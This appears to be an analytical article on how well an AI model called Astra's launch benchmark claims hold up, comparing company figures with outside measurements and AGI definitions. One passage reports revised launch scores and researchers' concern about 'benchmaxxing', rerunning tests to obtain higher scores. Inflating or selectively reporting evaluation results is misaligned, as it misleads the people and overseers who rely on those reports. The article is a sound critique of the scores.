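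A later version of the page again gives Fable 5.1 87.8% on FrontierMath and Sol 5.5% on the cybersecurity test. The FrontierMath percentages are consistent with a set of about 41 problems. If the set is that size, Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems.

An embargoed draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the launch page gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for the adapter at max and high effort respectively, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine score with a better one. OpenAI states on the launch page that each score is "the maximum at any effort". The highest of the six adapter scores is only 1.6 points above their average, so reporting the best score mattered far less than the choice of harness.

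OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omitted the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because settings often change in the last days before a launch.

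The revisions are weak evidence of deliberate inflation, because OpenAI reversed several of them and others raised the scores of Anthropic's models. But a reader's impression of Astra's lead in mathematics would have depended on which copy they saw. Chen proposes that companies explain what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would take OpenAI very little effort.

### What outsiders have measured

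ARC Prize confirmed the 99.9% score in its own runs, using the harness OpenAI recommended. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured Astra on a wider mix of tasks. TNW reports the firm's main results, and the newsletter Latent Space lists more of the gains and losses.

| Measure | OpenAI's launch figure | Outside figure | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 99.9% with the adapter, 62.7% with the Standard harness | Confirmed for the adapter |
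| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 61 | Agree |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 67 | Agree |
| Hallucination rate | 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol | 51%, down from 92% for Sol | Different tests, both showing a fall |
| GDPval | None published | About 80 Elo points below Sol on the firm's own version | No launch figure to check |

The two indices belong to Artificial Analysis, so OpenAI probably copied the firm's scores, and the agreement between their figures is not a separate confirmation. The indices do provide outside evidence of Astra's rank. Astra scored about the same as Sol on the Intelligence Index and roughly five points below Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led the coding index with 70, but OpenAI's table has no entry for it.

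Elo ratings come from comparisons between pairs of models, so a deficit of 80 points means Astra's work should win about 39% of the time against Sol's (1/(1 + 10^(80/400)) ≈ 0.39). Astra's better performance on unfamiliar games did not carry over to every kind of work, but the results do not show a general decline, since Astra gained about 80 points on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects.

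Most of the other launch figures come from OpenAI's own runs. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam; 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows; and 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, and one of its staff appears in the announcement, but the announcement gives no score measured by Epoch AI. Outsiders with the same items and settings could repeat these tests, but they can't repeat OpenAI's internal tests of design, data science and database work unless OpenAI releases the tasks.

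OpenAI also published two new proofs about prime numbers. In one, Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Mathematicians can check both proofs for themselves, but they can't check how often Astra fails on such problems.

### Has anyone searched for failures?

Outside experts assessed Astra's hacking skills for OpenAI and found that it could break into well-protected browsers. That kind of assessment tests for a dangerous ability in one field and is not designed to find ordinary tasks that the system can't do.

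In ARC Prize's games, Astra wrote down the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) found this impressive but said that nobody knew how robust the ability was, which is what an auditor would most want to know. He expected problems with open-ended tasks and complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had received early access.

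Marcus suggested trying Astra on ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage in 2024. To his knowledge, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. If so, failing them would be weak evidence against human-level ability, although success could be strong evidence for a broader claim.

The published outside results include some weaknesses. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored two to three points lower than Sol in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also fell far short of the experts on HEP-Ex-Bench's particle-physics tasks. These were fixed tests rather than searches for failures, and neither set of results shows a kind of task that most people do reliably and Astra cannot.

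Forrester did not run an audit either. It assessed Astra largely from the ARC-AGI-3 results, and some of its evidence needs checking. For example, Forrester says Astra wrote its own Python libraries during the games, but ARC Prize's summary mentions only a shorthand, and ARC Prize's default policy does not let models run code.

None of these studies and reviews is an adversarial audit of Astra's generality. Its economic value also remained an open question on 28 October, when EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* noted that OpenAI had still reported no GDPval result.

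An auditor could start from the known limits of the games. ARC-AGI-3 is deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The auditor could add random events or change a rule halfway through to see whether people adapt and Astra does not. Forrester reports that what Astra learns "dies with the run", a weakness that matters in almost any job. To test for lasting learning, the auditor could teach Astra a game, then test it on a variant in a new session a week later.

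### The evidence and the verdicts

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Who produced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra can learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% and 99.9% on semi-private games | ARC Prize | Repeated runs, and a first attempt at a new kind of task |
| It learns as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of completed levels | ARC Prize, using the adapter | A comparison that includes computing, and tasks other than games |
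| It leads in computer use and professional work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | OpenAI | Outside runs and a human baseline |
| It can do most economically valuable work | Mixed results against Sol on office tasks | Artificial Analysis | Whole jobs, done without help, compared with people |
| It has no important gaps | No direct evidence | Nobody in the work above | An adversarial audit with agreed criteria |

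The definitions of AGI give different verdicts on this evidence:

- **OpenAI's charter:** Undecided. Nobody in this record compared Astra with people across most paid work, and OpenAI's own 41.4% on AutomationBench is a reason for doubt about its autonomy.
- **Hendrycks and colleagues:** Probably a fail. A verdict requires scores for all ten abilities, but a system that keeps nothing after a session would lose the marks for long-term memory storage.
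- **Chollet and ARC Prize:** Not established. Astra has matched people's efficiency only in the number of moves it needs, and only in one family of games.
- **Google DeepMind's levels:** At least "Emerging". Placing Astra at "Competent" would take comparisons with skilled adults over a much wider range of tasks.
- **Better than humans at cognitive tasks:** A pass, if the judge accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough.
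- **Forrester:** A pass at the first of four stages, by Forrester's own scoring.

Huang's statement gets no verdict, because he did not say what he meant by AGI.
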